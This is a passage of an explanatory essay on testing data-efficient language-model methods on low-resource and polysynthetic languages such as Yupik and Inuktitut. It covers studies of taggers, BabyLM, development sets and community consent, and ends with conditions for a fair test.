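Even after training, the grammar passages added at most 1.5 points. The test may underestimate their value, because the program chose passages that shared strings of letters with the sentence. This finds passages with the same words, but not necessarily the rule the sentence requires.

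This method would have another weakness with Inuktitut or Yupik. It looks for dictionary entries that resemble each written word, but a long word resembles many entries, and sound changes hide some of its morphemes. The training languages included a variety of Rarámuri, which Ebrahimi and colleagues class as polysynthetic, but the researchers didn't report a separate score for it.

### Leaving the grammar to a program

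If models are good at combining meanings but poor at applying grammar, developers can leave the grammar to hand-written rules. *LLM-Assisted Rule Based Machine Translation for Low/No-Resource Languages* (2024) does this for Owens Valley Paiute, an Indigenous language of California. A rule-based builder produces correct sentences with a subject, a verb and optionally an object, and a language model connects these to ordinary English. Šnajdr and colleagues list follow-up work from 2025 and 2026 that also pairs models with rules or finite-state analysers.

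The limits of such a system are easier to see than those of a model working alone. Its grammar is as accurate as its rules, but it can't express anything the builder doesn't cover. A sentence with a subordinate clause, for example, would have to be simplified or split.

Rules can also help when a model has to apply them itself, if people first put them into a suitable form. Ravikumar and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which grammatical rules written as code improved translation. But experts had to write that code, and few small language communities have time for such work.

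For polysynthetic languages, Elsner and Needle's experiment is half of such a system, with an analyser dividing the words and a model interpreting the parts. To produce words, a model could choose the morphemes for "you can bring your knife" and a finite-state program could join them and apply the sound changes. The model would still have to get the morphemes and their order right, but it wouldn't have to apply rules such as *savik* losing its "k" before *-ggiq*. Someone would have to write the program, and like Uqailaut, it would fail on unfamiliar spellings.

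## Must data-efficient methods be tested on these languages?

Data-efficient methods must be tested on these languages if their developers claim that the methods will help languages with little text. Researchers often support this claim by training on a small sample of English, but this leaves out much of what makes a low-resource language difficult. Developers who claim only that a method works in English don't need to test it on other languages.

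The case for testing rests on three premises.

1. Developers often justify methods that learn from little data by pointing to low-resource languages.
2. They often test these methods on a well-supplied language, usually English, after removing most of its text.
3. Removing text changes only the amount. The sample still has English word structure, clean text on many subjects, a tokenizer and settings that suit English, and often a large set of extra labelled examples.

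If all of this is true, a good score on the sample is weak evidence that the method will work in Yupik. This is Bender's argument about hidden dependence on English, applied to claims about how much data a method needs.

### The same number of words

Suppose a developer cuts the English New Testament to 119,482 running words, the length of the Yupik one, to imitate the Yupik text. The estimates below use Heaps' law with β at 0.6 for the English sample and assume, as before, that half of the English word forms and 62 percent of the Yupik ones occur only once.

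| | English sample | Yupik |
|---|---|---|
| Running words | 119,482 | 119,482 |
| Distinct word forms | about 5,500 | 32,532 |
| Forms that occur once | about 2,800 | about 20,200 |
| New forms in the next 1,000 running words | about 23 | about 169 |
| Share of the New Testament it contains | 44% | 100% |

A model that had learned every word in its training sample would recognise about 98 percent of the running words in further English text, but only 83 percent in Yupik. A model that splits words into pieces would be less affected by unseen words, but only if it can use the pieces.

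No English sample can match the Yupik text in both its content and its share of new words. By Heaps' law, the English would have to be cut further, to about 800 running words, before one word in six was new. The law is unreliable for texts that short, but even a few thousand words would be too few to learn much else from.

### What else a small sample leaves out

*High-Resource Methodological Bias in Low-Resource Investigations* (2022) directly tests whether cutting down a large dataset imitates a small one. Random samples from large datasets were poor substitutes in both machine translation and part-of-speech tagging (labelling each word as a noun, verb and so on). One reason is that a large dataset tends to have richer content, and a random sample keeps some of that variety. The other is that a small dataset may be of higher quality, if experts made it carefully. A simulation can therefore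 make a method look better or worse than it is.

Real low-resource languages also tend to lack reference works and tests. *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (2026) calls its experiments on reduced datasets "data-constrained" and keeps "low-resource" for languages that really have few resources. The languages in those experiments still had large bilingual dictionaries, and the text covered the range of subjects found on the web instead of coming from a few sources such as scripture or government documents.

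### Development sets

A development set consists of labelled examples that developers keep out of training and use to make decisions, such as when to stop training. Training for too long can make a model fit its few examples so closely that it gets worse at new ones. But when a language has 600 labelled words, setting some aside leaves fewer for the model to learn from.

In *Towards Realistic Practices In Low-Resource Natural Language Processing*, Kann, Cho and Bowman (2019) found that some recent studies of low-resource settings used a development set larger than the training set. One study trained on 100 examples and used 1,000 for development.

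They repeated three such experiments and saved two versions of each model from the same training run. The first was saved when the model did best on the language's own development set, and the second at a point chosen in advance using other languages. For example, if models for two other languages did best after 14 and 18 passes through the data, the second version was saved after pass 16. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

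| Task | Datasets | Own development set | Other languages | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 103 | 51.3 | 50.0 | −18.0 |
| Modernising old spellings | 10 | 74.9 | 74.2 | −2.4 |
| Converting names to another script | 5 | 21.8 | 22.3 | +1.3 |

The average differences are small, so unrealistic development sets did not produce most of the success in these experiments. But the effect on a single language can be large. In Azeri, inflection accuracy fell from 64 to 46 percent because the stopping point was chosen using the other languages, which put it at 324 passes instead of 217. This was the largest of 103 differences, so it is probably due partly to luck, but accuracy fell in 72 of the 103 languages and rose in only 23.

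The experiment may underestimate the problem, because it changed only the stopping point. The other settings came from the original studies and may have been chosen using development sets. But Kann and colleagues concede that the usual practice may be good enough for comparing methods under equal conditions, when the exact scores don't matter.

Researchers can also shrink development sets instead of giving them up. *Transfer Learning and Distant Supervision for Multilingual Transformer Models* (2020), a study of African languages, reduced the development set by the same factor as the training set, so a model with ten labelled sentences for training had ten for development. This had only a small effect on the results. A developer with twenty labelled sentences might still do better to train on all of them.

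### Taggers that needed good dictionaries

Researchers found larger failures when they tested part-of-speech taggers with the resources that low-resource languages really have. Developers had designed these taggers for languages without labelled sentences, but had mostly tested them on languages with good dictionaries, where some scored over 80 percent.

*Weakly Supervised POS Taggers Perform Poorly on Truly Low-Resource Languages* (Kann, Lacroix and Søgaard, 2020) tested several taggers on 15 languages, including Amharic, Faroese, Kazakh and Tamil. Two of the taggers looked up a word's English translations in a bilingual dictionary and took its possible part-of-speech labels from them. One kept only the most frequent label, and the other kept all of them for the model to select from during training.

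As a control, the researchers ran the main taggers on German, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, once with similarly poor resources and once with better dictionaries and with training text from a curated collection instead of Wikipedia. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Tagger | 15 low-resource languages | 5 well-supplied languages, poor resources | 5 well-supplied languages, better resources |
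|---|---|---|---|
| Groups similar words without labels | 34 | 39 | 62 |
| Uses a dictionary of possible labels | 39 | 37 | 69 |
| Keeps all labels of the translations | 41 | 43 | 72 |
| Keeps the most frequent label | 41 | 50 | 77 |

The best tagger, which was also trained to reproduce each word's spelling, labelled an average of 42 percent of words correctly in the low-resource languages.

The control suggests that poor resources caused most of the failure. With similarly poor resources, the taggers scored at most 9 points higher in the well-supplied languages than in the others, and one scored lower. Better resources then added 23 to 32 points. A developer could therefore have found much of the problem by testing in German with a dictionary as small and unreliable as those for Faroese or Amharic.

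This supports the demand for realistic conditions but provides little evidence about the effect of word structure. None of the 15 languages is Inuit, Yupik or from the Americas, and a polysynthetic language might have caused further problems that a bad German dictionary could not reproduce.

### BabyLM and BabyBabelLM

BabyLM is a yearly contest to train language models on amounts of text closer to what a child encounters. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest rules, which allow up to 100 million words in one track and up to 10 million in another. The leaderboard counts only a fixed amount of training, usually ten passes through the text, to limit the advantage of teams with more computing power.

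Even the smaller track, at 10 million words, allows about 20 times as much content as the St. Lawrence Island Yupik book collection. Judging by the Yupik and English New Testaments, the collection has about as much content as 490,000 English words.

The contest provided only English training text until 2026, when the organisers added a multilingual track in English, Dutch and Chinese. They chose few languages because many would have required more training data than the contest allows, and they wanted languages with plenty of tests. Dutch resembles English and shares its script, while Chinese does neither. Comparing the three is a reasonable way to study transfer between languages, but all of them have plenty of text and none forms words from especially long chains of morphemes. The organisers encouraged researchers to cover other languages in workshop papers.

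Success in this track can also depend on resources that a low-resource language lacks. *Qwenfant* (2026) describes the model that ranked first when its developers submitted it. They had a large language model summarise the contest's English text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. Together with other improvements, this raised the score 11 points above the baseline. Anyone using this method for Yupik would need a model that already translates well into Yupik. GPT-5 translated poorly even into Inuktitut, which has far more text than Yupik.

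Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues (2025) covered many more languages in *BabyBabelLM*, a collection of child-directed speech, schoolbooks, children's stories and similar text in 45 languages. They grouped the languages by amount of text, using the byte premium to make the amounts comparable. Nine languages have the equivalent of 100 million English words, 15 have 10 million and 21 have 1 million. They argue that developers can't show that a model learns like a child without testing it in varied languages, since children can learn any of them.

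The collection includes agglutinative languages such as Turkish, Hungarian and isiZulu, but none from the Americas or the Arctic. Even its smallest datasets have about twice as much content as the Yupik book collection. The kind of text also varies between languages. About 96 percent of the Persian text is educational material, while the English collection has none. Jumelet and colleagues warn that such differences limit direct comparisons between languages.

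Their results raise a further problem for any contest with very little text, because a test can't show which method uses its data best if every method scores close to guessing. On MultiBLiMP, which tests agreement, most models trained on 100 million words scored above 80 percent. With 1 million words, the Turkish model scored 65 percent and the Hungarian one 69. On most of the other tests, including reading comprehension and reasoning, the models scored close to guessing whatever the language.

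### Do methods keep their ranking?

Lower scores are expected in a low-resource language. A developer choosing a method needs to know whether the best one in English is also the best in other languages, and the evidence on this is mixed.

The strongest case for English results carrying over comes from isiXhosa, an agglutinative language of South Africa. *BabyLMs for isiXhosa* (Matzopoulos, Hendriks and colleagues, 2025) trained two BabyLM designs, ELC-BERT and MLSM, on 13 million words of isiXhosa. ELC-BERT had won its English BabyLM contest, and MLSM had come second in the 10-million-word track. The table compares them with a standard model trained on the same text, and with a large multilingual model adapted to isiXhosa and its closest relatives.

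| Model | Parts of speech | Finding names | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard design | 87.0 | 85.4 | 97.6 |
| MLSM | 87.4 | 87.0 | 95.4 |
| ELC-BERT | 87.7 | 88.6 | 95.0 |
| Adapted multilingual model | 88.3 | 90.4 | 98.2 |

ELC-BERT beat the standard design on two of the three tasks, so much of its advantage carried over to isiXhosa. It did not beat the best multilingual model, although in English it had outperformed models trained on far more text. Matzopoulos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training text. The English contest supplied carefully chosen text, such as speech to children and simplified Wikipedia articles, while the isiXhosa text came from the web.

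Other methods did less well outside English. *Syntactic Inductive Bias in Transformer Language Models* (Gessler and Schneider, 2023) tested two ways of giving a model information about sentence structure. One rewards the model for connecting grammatically related words, and the other limits part of its attention to words that are close together in the grammar of the sentence. This information should help most when text is scarce, but researchers had previously evaluated both methods only on English.

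The new test used Wolof, Coptic, Maltese, Uyghur and Ancient Greek, with 0.5 million to 9 million tokens each. For parsing sentences, the plain model averaged 77.9 and the versions with extra information scored 76.6 to 77.6. For finding names, which the researchers could test in only three of the languages, the plain model averaged 84.4 and the others scored 85.4 to 88.0. Across seven tasks, Gessler and Schneider found only small and scattered gains.

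The model was also much smaller than those in the original studies, so this isn't a clean comparison with English. The methods also require a grammatical analysis of every training sentence. An automatic analyser for Wolof probably makes more mistakes than one for English, so the methods may have failed because their input was bad. If so, a better analyser might fix the problem, though until then the methods still fail for Wolof speakers.

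The ranking of the taggers also changed. Keeping only the most frequent label was clearly the best method in the high-resource languages, but no better than keeping all the labels in the low-resource ones. Another tagger was also trained to predict how common the next word is, which its inventors had found useful. In the low-resource languages, this extra task lowered average accuracy from 41.4 to 39.0 percent. Kann and colleagues suspect that word frequencies from such small texts are unreliable.

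BabyBabelLM compared GPT-BERT, which won the 2024 BabyLM contest, with a simpler GPT-2 model, and GPT-BERT did worse in the languages tested. This doesn't show that their ranking depends on the language, because English was one of those languages and GPT-BERT had barely been tuned.

Methods of dividing words show the clearest differences in performance between polysynthetic languages and others. BPE, for example, did best in English and Spanish but never in the polysynthetic languages that Schwartz and colleagues tested. ELC-BERT changes the connections between a model's layers, which have no obvious link to word length. A new tokenizer may therefore need testing on these languages more urgently than a new network design, though there are too few examples to be sure.

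### Objections from researchers

Tests in low-resource languages are often too small to rank methods reliably. The Marathi test for the taggers had 47 sentences and the Tagalog one about 200 words. If a tagger gets half of 200 words right, the margin of error from chance alone is about 7 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to show that the tagger is far below 90 percent, but not to rank two taggers that score 49 and 52. Testing both taggers on the same words and averaging over several languages helps. A larger English test also reduces random error, but it can't remove the error that comes from testing a different language.

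Researchers may also have good reasons to work on one language. Someone who studies how English-speaking children learn grammar doesn't need data from Inuktitut, and a company may want a small English model that runs on a phone. The argument is no objection to such work as long as its claims are equally narrow. It is useful to show that a method needs little English text, but researchers need evidence from low-resource languages before they predict that the method will help there.

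Invented languages could separate causes better than real ones. A researcher can create two that share the same vocabulary and content and differ only in the number of suffixes, which no pair of real languages allows. Petty and colleagues tested the effect of verb endings in this way. But such an experiment includes only the difficulties its designers thought of, and theirs left out much of what makes Inuktitut hard. Real languages are therefore a better test of whether a method fails, though invented ones can help explain why.

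### What do speakers gain?

Even a well-designed test can give speakers of the language too little in return for their work. They supply the text and check the answers, but the developer may publish a paper without making anything they can use.

*Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say* (Baker, 2026) reports the views of two developers working in Inuit regions of Canada. Robin Anawak, a researcher in Iqaluit who is building a translation tool for learners, sees enormous potential in AI to help people learn Inuktitut and use it online. According to a national survey, younger Inuit were less likely to speak it very well in 2022 than in 2017. Ali Mehdi of Heritage Lab, which works in northern Quebec, objects to how companies obtained their data. He says that "communities weren't given a choice" and that ChatGPT answers questions in Inuktitut with gibberish.

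Mehdi blames the gibberish on the lack of consent and consultation. Consent alone wouldn't improve a model, and the small amount of text probably causes much of the problem. But consultation could bring in speakers who notice bad output before a company releases it.

Microsoft's translation tool for Inuktitut shows that speakers can be consulted without having control. According to Up Here's *Safe Mode* (2026), Microsoft trained the system on public documents, and the government of Nunavut hired Inuktitut speakers to check its output. Many people welcomed the tool for use in health care, workplaces and families, but Northerners working in AI saw a drawback in the government handing its data to a large company. The tool translates much better than GPT-5, so speakers got something useful in return.

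Other projects try to keep communities in control. According to LEARN Quebec's *The Hello Kwey Podcast 2* (2025), Heritage Lab is a nonprofit with an Indigenous-majority board, and communities own the tools it builds. In Arctic Inspiration Prize's *Ai! Inuktitut Preservation Project*, several communities in Nunavik, the Inuit region of northern Quebec, are to help develop and check writing tools for their own dialects. A single score for "Inuktitut" would be of limited use to them, because a model could do well in one dialect and badly in another.

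Tests can benefit communities even when the method fails. A school or health service can learn from a bad result not to rely on a tool, and speakers of a small language have few other ways to check a developer's claims. The Greenlandic Wikipedia shows the harm that can result when people publish machine translations that nobody has checked.

A community organisation could serve both sides by keeping the test questions private, running developers' models on them and publishing only the scores. This would keep the questions out of training data, so the test would stay valid, and the community could refuse access or charge for it. Other researchers would find it harder to check the test for mistakes, so the organisation would need outside reviewers it trusts.

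### What a fair test would require

A fair test of a claim to help low-resource languages would meet seven conditions.

1. The developers name the languages their claim covers and test on several of them. If the claim covers polysynthetic languages, they include at least two that build words differently, such as Yupik and Mohawk.
2. They count everything the method uses, including dictionaries, grammatical analysers and any model that writes training text.
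3. They choose settings on other languages, or take the development set from the same small supply of examples. With 600 labelled words, setting aside 100 for development and 100 for testing leaves 400 for training.
4. They train on the text that the language really has, with its spelling variation, and also test on the kinds of text that speakers want to use.
5. They run the same method on a language with simple words and equally little text, and on a well-supplied language cut down to the same content. This is the two-by-two comparison that separates word structure from scarcity.
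6. They compare the method with a simple alternative over several training runs, report the uncertainty and use a measure that doesn't depend on how a tokenizer divides the text.
7. Speakers consent to the use of their text, receive payment for checking the answers and decide who may keep the data.

A cheap first version of the test could use translations of the New Testament. A developer could train models on the same books in English, in a low-resource language with simple word structure, and in several polysynthetic languages, then measure the total surprisal, in bits, on a gospel left out of training. The amount of content would be the same in every language, but a good result would show only that the models predict scripture well. Conversation, news and translation would still need tests that speakers help to write.
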